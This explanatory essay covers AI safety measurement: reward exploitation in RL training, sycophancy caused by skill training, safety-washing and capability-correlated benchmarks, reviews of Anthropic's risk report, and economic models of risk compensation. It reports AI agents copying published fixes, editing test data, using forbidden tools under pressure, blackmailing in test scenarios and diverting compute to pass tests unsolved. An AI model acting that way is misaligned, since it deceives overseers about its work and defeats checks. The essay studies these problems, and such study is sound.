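Preventing reward exploitation may make agents better at research in general. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on scaling up reinforcement learning "towards self-improvement", describes agents that were supposed to repair a bug but copied the published fix instead. The developers cleared stored files that might contain solutions, had an agent search for further shortcuts, and kept auditing during training. With the shortcuts closed, the agent has to learn debugging to earn its reward. Likewise, an agent asked to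 reduce a model's error rate is useless if it edits the test data, but if it runs sound experiments it can help build stronger AI. People disagree about whether safety researchers should welcome that.

### Adding a skill without losing alignment

Rewarding a useful skill can have side effects even when the reward is accurate. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed one and asked the assistant to confirm it. The proposed answers were always right, so the assistant always agreed.

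The model got better at these problems and at related calculations absent from the data. It also became more likely to confirm users' wrong answers in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only cases where the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so the increase reflects sycophancy rather than ignorance.

In another experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep the bad behaviour within medicine. The harmful advice stood in for traits that are useful in one job but dangerous elsewhere, such as the slight power-seeking that a model managing workers might need.

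The study compared seven ways of preserving alignment with a small set of examples of good behaviour. Simply mixing these examples into the training taught the model the examples but didn't improve its behaviour in general. Giving them more weight protected alignment but reduced how much the model learned of the task. The same trade-off appeared across the methods, although some balanced the two goals better than others.

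One of the better methods was a penalty for drifting on the alignment examples. In a standard form, training minimises

$$\text{loss}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,E_{x\in A}\left[\text{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

L_task is the error on the new skill, A is the set of alignment examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence again measures drift from the starting model. Unlike InstructGPT's drift penalty, which applied to all the prompts in its reinforcement learning, this one applies only to the alignment examples, so it leaves the model freer to change on the task.

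For instance, suppose the starting model corrects a user's false claim about a capital city 90% of the time and agrees with it 10% of the time. If training changes these figures to 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.01. If it changes them to 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.51. The second change is eight times as large as the first, but its penalty is about 40 times as large, so the method allows small changes and strongly discourages big ones.

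A commenter was surprised that the penalty did so much better than mixing in the alignment examples, because if the starting model wrote those examples, the penalty should amount to giving them more weight. In the mathematics experiment, the best result came from another method, which removed the part of each task update that would affect the alignment examples. Sun and colleagues did the reverse, adjusting the safety update to protect reasoning. But results varied widely across six training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

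Azarbal and colleagues used small models, little alignment data and training sets whose bias a careful reader could spot. The trade-off they found is therefore better evidence about adding a skill to a finished model than about large models that learn helpfulness and harmlessness together, as Anthropic's did. The choice of alignment examples also mattered greatly. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the alignment examples were about that topic, so a developer would need some idea in advance of where the bad behaviour would appear.

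## Statistical comparisons across models, and the charge of safety-washing

A training experiment compares versions of one model, but outsiders rarely see that comparison when a company announces a product. They see a table of scores for finished models, in which the new model often beats the old one on safety tests and on everything else. If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, such a table can make ordinary product improvement look like progress on safety, which critics call safety-washing.

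### Misdescription and honest confusion

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", the practice of making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the term on LessWrong, although a commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl's example was a company that wanted to train models to use every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl understood the company to be arguing this partly because the work would involve collecting feedback about people's preferences. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but knew only what was on the company's website.

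*Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists several harms of the practice. People lose track of what safety means, and some go to work for companies they would otherwise avoid. The public may relax too early. A company that gets credit for the safety label also has less reason to do expensive safety work.

The charge can hold even if the advertised measure does some good. Hotel signs ask guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet, and reuse also saves the hotel money on laundry. Scholl thinks the signs probably do help the environment a little. The complaint is about how the hotel describes its motives and the size of the benefit.

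Greenwashing is easier to prove than safety-washing, as a commenter on Vaintrob's post pointed out. An outsider can measure a company's carbon emissions, but there is no agreed measure of the right approach to AI safety. Critics can therefore use the charge against people who only have different priorities, such as researchers who want today's models to produce less hateful text.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any case where people mistake a technique for safety research although it improves safety no more than it improves a model's other qualities. Some of the causes it describes involve a motive to mislead, as when a company wants good publicity or a researcher wants a grant. But people can also mislabel work without being dishonest, because they tend to count anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work.

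A test called BBQ shows how the confusion can arise. It measures social bias with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks someone anyway may be relying on a stereotype. BBQ also has a version in which the text supplies the answer. That version is mostly a reading test, and scores on it rise strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues call it a mistake that developers such as Google DeepMind still report it as a safety measure. Statistics can show that a score is easy to misread this way, but not whether a company misread it on purpose.

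### A capability score for each model

To find out which safety tests mostly measure capability, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They first standardised each benchmark, so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then combined the results into one number per model:

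$$z_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\text{mean}_j}{\text{sd}_j},\qquad \text{capability}_i=\sum_j w_j z_{ij}$$

Here x is the score of model i on benchmark j. The weights w are the first principal component, so they spread the models out as much as possible, given that their squares add up to 1. In this data, the weighted sum captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

The table works through five invented models and two capability benchmarks. Higher is safer in the last three columns.

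| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Ignorance of weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 70 | −1.06 | 45 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 55 | −1.41 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 50 | 65 | −0.35 | 60 | 90 | 55 |
| D | 60 | 75 | 0.71 | 55 | 60 | 45 |
| E | 80 | 85 | 2.12 | 75 | 70 | 30 |

The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so model E's 80 standardises to 1.5, as does its reading score. Two positively correlated benchmarks always get equal weights of about 0.71, so E's capability score is 0.71 × 1.5 + 0.71 × 1.5, or 2.12 with unrounded weights.

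The last step is to rank the models by capability and by each safety test, and compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For each of the n models, d is the difference between its two ranks. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1 and opposite rankings give −1. On truthfulness, only C and D swap ranks, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.2 for jailbreak resistance and −0.9 for ignorance of weapons. A company that replaced model C with model E could advertise a 15-point gain in truthfulness without having done any work on it, and would probably not mention the 25-point fall in the last column.

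### The benchmarks of 2024

Ren and colleagues used two reference points for a high correlation. The math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at about 0.82, and ordinary AI capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, again with higher scores meaning safer.

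| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving good replies in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
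| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, sex or race | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

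The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Roughly half the benchmarks in the study correlated highly with the capability score, and replacing that score with the amount of computing used in training gave similar results.

A benchmark's name was a poor guide to how closely its scores tracked capability. AdvGLUE sounds like a test of robustness because it adds typos, paraphrases and other attacks to an older set of language tasks. Its correlation with capability was 0.66, against 0.62 for the same tasks without the attacks. The choice of formula also mattered. On the same questions, the correlation was 0.20 for calibration error and 0.96 for the Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration.

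More capable models were more sycophantic, but the trend was almost as strong among models that had only been pretrained. Preference training such as RLHF therefore can't be the whole explanation for the trend.

These figures are now dated, because they describe only the models tested, which were of the Llama 3 and Mixtral generation. Ren and colleagues suspected that what some tests measured had already changed over time. Researchers had built ANLI, a language test, from examples that fooled the best models of its day. It may once have measured something distinct from general capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82.

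### Small samples of related models

A study of newer models shows how easily such correlations mislead. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. AgentHarm gives the model harmful tasks to carry out itself. The other two test resistance to prompt injection.

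Across 18 models, the correlation between recognising harmless records in R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. With only seven models it was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. That would have been easy to explain, since a model that rarely flags harmless behaviour might also rarely refuse harmful requests.

The change in sample alone could explain the difference. Two unrelated rankings of seven models will show a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. For five models, as in the invented table, 10 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative. Researchers who compare several benchmarks, each with several scoring methods, have many opportunities to find such a pattern. Wang and colleagues found another in the correlation between recognising harmless records and MMLU, the general knowledge test, which was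 0.85 for their first nine models and 0.16 for 20.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 18 models, because the models came from eight developers and those from the same developer tend to share training data and methods. Leaving out a single developer could move the correlation from +0.02 to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness. It gave 12 models tasks with two tools, one safe and one that the instructions forbade because of the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, while a series of messages put the model under growing pressure to finish. This design is meant to measure what a model is inclined to do, separately from its skill. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%.

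Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety, and concluded that the two are largely decoupled. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.10 refers to safe or unsafe behaviour.) Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion. Even if the models were independent observations, the usual 95% interval around 0.10 would run from about −0.50 to 0.64, which is compatible with a substantial relationship in either direction. The models also weren't independent. All three Gemini models used the forbidden tool in 68% to 79% of scenarios, so they may be closer to one observation than to three.

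Sehwag and colleagues' choice of capability measure is also odd. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had analysed as an alignment benchmark.

The results are less clear in larger samples. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, it rose from +0.08 to +0.34 as the sample grew to 41. The uncertainty is wide enough that both changes may be noise. Safety did differ between developers, even when their models had similar capability scores. Developers' choices may well matter a great deal, but the comparison can't show which ones.

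### Scores that reward the wrong thing

Wang and colleagues also found a fault that has nothing to do with sample size. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all of them, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. On a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the same program gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

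AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The top safety score among the 18 models, 0.89, went to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got only about 30% on GPQA, where guessing gets 25%. It may have refused most of the tasks or been unable to finish them, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The difference matters because a more capable successor might finish tasks that this model tried and failed to complete.

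### Should safety research be separable from capability?

Ren and colleagues conclude from their results that safety research should pursue goals that researchers can measurably separate from general capability. They reason that a safety property that improves whenever companies build bigger models will improve anyway, so safety researchers would do better to put their limited effort into problems that persist or get worse. A separable benchmark is also harder to abuse, since a company can't raise its score just by spending more on training.

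"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" considers a milder solution, in which researchers may use any benchmark as long as they compare safety methods on the same model, but questions whether this practice would last. According to the paper, early research on images with blur or noise used measures that controlled for capability, and later work drifted away from them.

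The rule is good at catching relabelled capability work, but it can also exclude real safety properties. For example, better comprehension makes an agent less likely to misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong files, which is dangerous. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the problem will solve itself in time, because it describes how the models rank, not how good they are. In the invented table, truthfulness rises almost perfectly with capability, yet the best model scores only 75, so someone who needs 99 next year can't simply wait for model F.

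A correlation across models also doesn't explain any particular improvement. TruthfulQA scores correlate closely with capability across models, but RLHF greatly raised GPT-3's score without making the model larger, while some of its capability scores fell. A reader who knew only the correlation would have attributed that gain to capability.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from a benchmark to a whole field. GPQA was designed to provide hard questions for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do. Those experiments measure how well the people do. An unaided model's GPQA score unsurprisingly tracks capability, but this is little evidence about whether the supervision methods work. Ren and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to researchers reporting the model's own score as progress in supervision.

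Passing the separability test doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would pass, since their correlation with capability would be near zero. A strongly negative correlation can also mislead, because the easiest way to get a high safety score on WMDP is to build a model that knows very little about anything.

A more forgiving version of the rule would ask how far a model's safety score exceeds what its capability predicts:

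$$\text{excess}=S-(a+b\times\text{capability})$$

Suppose a line fitted to other models predicts a safety score of 55 + 5 × capability. A company's old model has a capability of 1 and a safety score of 60, exactly as predicted. Its new model has a capability of 3 and scores 72, against a predicted 70. Only 2 of the 12 points gained look like differential progress. Users still benefit from all 12, so the company can truthfully say that the new model does better on this test, but crediting the whole gain to safety research would be misleading.

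This calculation depends on a good measure of capability and enough models to fit the line. Wang and colleagues caution that their capability measure covers only static knowledge, not planning or tool use. A developer can also manipulate the result by training its model on questions like those in the safety test, which produces a large excess because the score rises and capability doesn't. Separability doesn't prevent this, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that outsiders can hardly tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

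### Low risk and limited capability

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the risks from its models. According to the contents list, the first claim in its argument about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

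METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, as a best guess, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Material missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

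A statement that risk is low can thus be true without being evidence of progress in alignment. If risk is low only because models are weak, the reassurance no longer holds once they become more capable. Reviewing an assessment of Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) cited that model's "limited capabilities" as a reason for thinking sabotage unlikely. Models are now much stronger, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

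Calling Anthropic's report safety-washing would be unfair on this evidence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its own estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it let outsiders criticise its argument. It had the right to veto the October review or remove parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. But they worked only from the company's internal report, so they agreed with its argument without independently testing the models.

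Better behaviour doesn't guarantee lower risk when capability is rising. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations and causes 1 unit of harm each time, while its successor misbehaves in only 4% but can cause 5 units. A chart of misbehaviour rates would show a 60% improvement, even though expected harm per situation doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 units.

### Alignment as a selling point

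Some advocates welcome the overlap and use it to promote alignment research. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio tells American policymakers that alignment research is likely to be a competitive advantage. The firm compares it to the F-16, a fighter aircraft whose light design looked naive to military leaders until it outperformed heavier ones. Its main example from AI is RLHF, which companies adopted because it made their products better.

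AE Studio then lists ten recent results. For four of them, the main evidence is better answers to mathematics, commonsense or planning problems. In one, a model produces several candidate answers, recombines them and refines the best, which the firm describes as "aligning the inference process itself". If that counts as alignment, so does almost anything that makes a model better at its task. Another of the ten, averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF, reduces the loss of ability caused by training, which makes the alignment tax smaller but not negative.

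The firm also has an interest in the answer. It does alignment research and says that scaling this up needs support from government and industry. Its proposals include grants and preferential contracts for companies that adopt the best alignment methods. Whether a technique for solving mathematics problems counted as an alignment method would then matter a good deal.

Even so, there is a serious argument behind the pitch. AE Studio says that a model that reliably does what developers and users want is a better product, and reliability is a large part of safety in most kinds of engineering. Customers like good brakes, and carmakers are not accused of safety-washing for providing them. Similarly, a coding agent that stops inventing test results is both safer and more useful, and its developer deserves credit for the safety improvement even if it also pleases customers.

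Making a model more reliable does more to prevent accidents than to prevent misuse or bad goals. InstructGPT's shoplifting tips were a case of misuse, and a model that has learned the wrong goal may pursue it very competently. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm in malicious hands. A developer can reasonably cite fewer mistakes as a safety improvement, but needs evidence about misuse and bad goals as well to claim that the model is safe.

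### Checking a claim

Suppose a company announces its "safest model yet", with a higher truthfulness score and fewer successful jailbreaks. A reader could check the following:

- Whether the company tested the same model before and after the safety training. If it only compared this year's model with last year's, look for how closely the test follows capability among recent models.
- What a useless model would score. One that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so the jailbreak figure means little without the rate at which the model turns down innocent requests.
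- How many models a claimed trend rests on, how many developers made them, and whether the trend survives without any one developer.
- Whether the company trained on similar questions, and whether the model could have recognised that it was taking a test. Anthropic's report lists the second possibility among its own limitations.
- Which dangers the announcement leaves out. Truthfulness and jailbreak scores say nothing about whether the model knows more about weapons than its predecessor did.
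- Whether low risk depends on the model behaving well, on safeguards around it, or on its being too weak to do much damage. If it is weakness, ask what the company will rely on for the next model.
- Who checked the claim, what they could see, and whether the company could stop them from publishing.

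## Economic models of how developers respond to cheaper safety

A developer that has made its AI safer can respond by releasing a more powerful system or by letting more people use the AI for riskier work. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation, and it offsets some or all of the safety gain. If developers behave this way, a safety technique can work as intended and still leave the public in as much danger as before.

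### Seat belts and racing cars

The idea became well known through a study of American cars. Regulations from 1966 required seat belts and other safety devices. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared actual deaths with a statistical estimate of deaths without the rules, and found no benefit. He judged the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that the rules seemed to have caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so driver deaths stayed about the same.

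Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still thinks every safety regulation provokes some offsetting behaviour, and that the real argument is about how much.

Later studies of ordinary driving found less offsetting than he did. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but the protection from the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Seat belts can't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among people outside cars should rise. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tested this with American data from 1983 to 1997. Greater belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Some earlier studies had suggested otherwise,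 probably because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav dealt with this by using the changes in belt use that came from new laws.

Racing drivers seem to behave differently. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. On average, the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers have more to gain from recklessness than commuters do, since it may win them the race rather than save them a few minutes.

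### One developer

A small model with one AI developer and no rivals shows why the available gain matters so much. People outside the developer do an amount S of safety work. The developer then chooses C, which combines how capable its AI is with how widely it deploys it. C = 0 stands for the most that the developer can do without any risk of catastrophe. Above that, the chance that humanity survives is

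$$P=e^{-C/S}$$

More capability lowers this chance, and more safety work slows the decline. If things go well, the developer gets a payoff of C + k. If there is a catastrophe, it gets 0. The constant k is therefore how much better the developer considers a world without the risky AI than a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is P(C + k), which is highest where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{d}{dC}\left[e^{-C/S}(C+k)\right]=e^{-C/S}\left(1-\frac{C+k}{S}\right)=0$$

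The best choice is C = S − k when S is greater than k. When S is smaller, the risk isn't worth taking and the developer chooses C = 0. Putting C = S − k back into the first formula gives the chance of survival:

$$P=e^{-(1-k/S)}$$

If k is positive, this chance falls as S rises. The table shows the case of k = 1, first with no limit on capability and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Survival | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival |
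| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would have raised survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer had left capability at 1. Instead, the developer triples capability, and survival falls to 0.47. With more safety work, each unit of capability adds less risk, so the developer adds enough capability to raise the total risk.

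The result depends on k. If the developer thinks a world without the AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, k is 0 and the probability of survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks such a world would be worse than a catastrophe, k is negative and safety work raises the probability of survival. Most people would presumably think such a world better than a catastrophe, which makes k positive.

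Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 raises the developer's own expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.9, so the choice isn't a mistake for the developer even though survival becomes less likely. Whether anyone else should object depends on how much they stand to lose. For a person with the same view of the benefits but a k of 10, the expected payoff falls from 0.61 × 11, or 6.7, to 0.47 × 13, or 6.1. For someone with a k of 5, it rises slightly, so these two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about whether the safety work was worth doing.

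### When developers hold back

With a limit on capability, survival follows a U shape as safety work increases. It falls while the developer uses the added safety to increase capability, then recovers once capability reaches the limit. Recovery can require a large increase in safety work, which in the example has to rise from 2 to 6 before survival is back at 0.61.

Flying has probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made mass air travel possible, which led to many more accidents. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little reason to offset them by flying recklessly, which would save passengers only a little time and money.

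Compensation therefore happens only if safety concerns are already holding developers back. A developer that is going as fast as its money, chips and staff allow can't respond to a safety improvement by going faster. Some people who work on AI risk doubt that developers show much restraint, and if they are right, this objection to safety work fails. The usual reply is that restraint may grow as AI gets more dangerous, and compensation would grow with it. By 2026, OpenAI had reportedly cancelled a release over deceptive behaviour, and Anthropic was withholding some help with biology. These are signs of restraint, but neither shows that safety concerns were slowing the development of new models, so compensation seems more plausible for release and access than for the overall pace of research.

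Developers also take time to respond to a safety improvement by releasing a more dangerous system, and risk is lower until they do. If the improvement works only on systems they were going to release anyway, it gives them no new reason to release the ones they are holding back.

The developer may also misjudge how safe its AI is. If it believes that safety work is twice as effective as it is, it chooses C = 2S − k. With S = 2 and k = 1, C is then 3 instead of 1, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. Safety-washing can therefore do further harm, because a company that believes its own publicity will take risks it would otherwise refuse. An honest evaluation that corrected the mistake would bring survival back up to 0.61 without making the technology any safer. Much safety research similarly helps developers learn how dangerous their systems are, and risk compensation is not an argument against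 that research.

### Rivals

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety improvements to increase performance. In the model described in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), a company that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system, provided it avoids disaster. A safety breakthrough known to all companies lets each one get the same performance with less risk, or more performance with the same risk. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, explains that companies may choose more performance to beat their rivals, and that this can cancel the entire safety gain.

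A simpler, invented race shows how. Two companies compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a level of performance p, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. Performance also adds to the risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the first company's expected payoff is

$$e^{-(p_1+p_2)/S}\times\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = 1/S. Since the companies are identical, both choose p = S/2. Total performance is then S, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e⁻¹, or 0.37, for any amount of safety work. With S = 4, each company chooses 2. If they agreed to choose 1 instead, each would still win half the time, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 0.61, but a company that chose 1 alone would be worse off.

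In Trager and colleagues' model, the exception is when more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Companies at that point can't trade a safety breakthrough for more performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. Companies that care little about safety may already be there. In the invented race, a performance limit of 3 per company would stop the offsetting once S passed 6, and at S = 12 the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.61. Modeling Cooperation concludes, oddly, that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious. If companies are already fairly careful, small improvements may just encourage them to be less careful, and only the largest are sure to help.

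The same condition applies in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of two states racing for a risky technology, where risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of safety work when the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions of it.

The two approaches differ on how likely safety work is to backfire outright. In the one-developer model, it backfires whenever k is positive and capability is far from its limit. Modeling Cooperation considers backfiring highly unlikely in practice, because in the race model it requires both a particular rule for deciding the winner and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. The one-developer formula also assumes that safety work keeps helping however capable the AI becomes, which few real techniques are likely to do. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about chemical weapons does little to make a much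 more capable agent safe to run unsupervised.

Trager and colleagues' model also assumes that safety improvements don't move the performance limit, so it leaves out the overlap between safety and capability. If an improvement does move the limit, Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation even from companies at the limit, though probably less than from companies far below it. RLHF may move the limit, to the extent that more useful models help developers build better ones.

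Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the relationship between safety and performance into an equation. A company divides its computing between performance and safety, and gets

$$p=BX_p^{\beta},\qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}$$

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that spending is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow as spending increases. The company avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s). θ represents the alignment tax. Higher performance makes safety harder to achieve if θ is positive and easier if it is negative, which might happen where only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars.

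Suppose A and B are 1, α and β are 0.5, and a company spends 4 units on safety. It then raises its spending on performance from 4 to 16 units, which doubles performance from 2 to 4. With θ = 1, its chance of avoiding disaster falls from 50% to 33%. With θ = 0, the chance stays at 67%. With θ = −0.5, it rises from 74% to 80%, so spending more on performance also makes the company's AI safer.

A weaker overlap can matter too. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical companies race, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this example. At θ = 0.5, safety still reduces performance somewhat, but cheaper computing would lower the overall risk. Nobody has measured θ for the kinds of safety that would prevent a catastrophe. The concern is about the kinds of safety that customers don't notice, because competition already rewards the ones they do.

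*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the way firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

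In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical number. Below that number, firms put some of the extra resources into safety, and the risk can fall. A safety technique that also made researchers more productive might have similar effects, though the model doesn't cover that case.

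### Who pays for accidents

Most AI failures are not catastrophes, but someone still bears the losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Agencies will therefore spend money on safety themselves and pay the provider more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety even if it bears none of the losses from accidents.

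Safety investment here means collecting extra training examples. The provider collects n of them, which help every agency, though less than examples from the agency's own work would. Each agency then collects

$$k^*=\max(0,\;k_m-n^{\rho})$$

The constant k_m is the amount of protection the agency would choose on its own, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the agency. Suppose k_m is 1,000 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 250,000 examples, they are worth 500 of the agency's own, so the agency collects 500. If the provider collects 640,000, they are worth 800, so the agency collects 200. Either way, the agency's total protection is 1,000. Once the provider's examples are worth more than 1,000, the agency collects none, and further investment by the provider raises the total.

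The agencies here cut their own safety work, whereas risk compensation means doing something more dangerous. But the practical result is similar, because small improvements by the provider leave total safety unchanged and large ones raise it.

Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little because it bargains separately with each agency and captures only part of the value that its safety work creates. The agencies would jointly be willing to pay for more, but they can't arrange this through separate bargains. Competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. In the model, minimum safety standards raise investment, but strict ones can cut profits enough to slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

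This is good support for the view that ordinary commerce can pay for some safety. It doesn't extend to catastrophes, which Tsoy explicitly excludes, modelling instead smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. A travel agency can't bear the cost of a pandemic, and its customers won't pay a premium to prevent one. Tsoy also assumes that AI changes businesses' costs only slightly, so businesses in the model have little room to respond to safer AI by using much more of it.

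Market forces can also offset safety measures without anyone deciding to take more risk. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some of their computing from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Firms can pay for checks that discourage this. When every firm does so, the agents do more useful work, and firms want more human workers alongside them. The number of workers is fixed, so wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. The model's agents care partly about profit, so their incentive to divert computing goes back up, which undoes part of the improvement. Moving some spending from AI capacity to checks can still make people better off if firms do it together.

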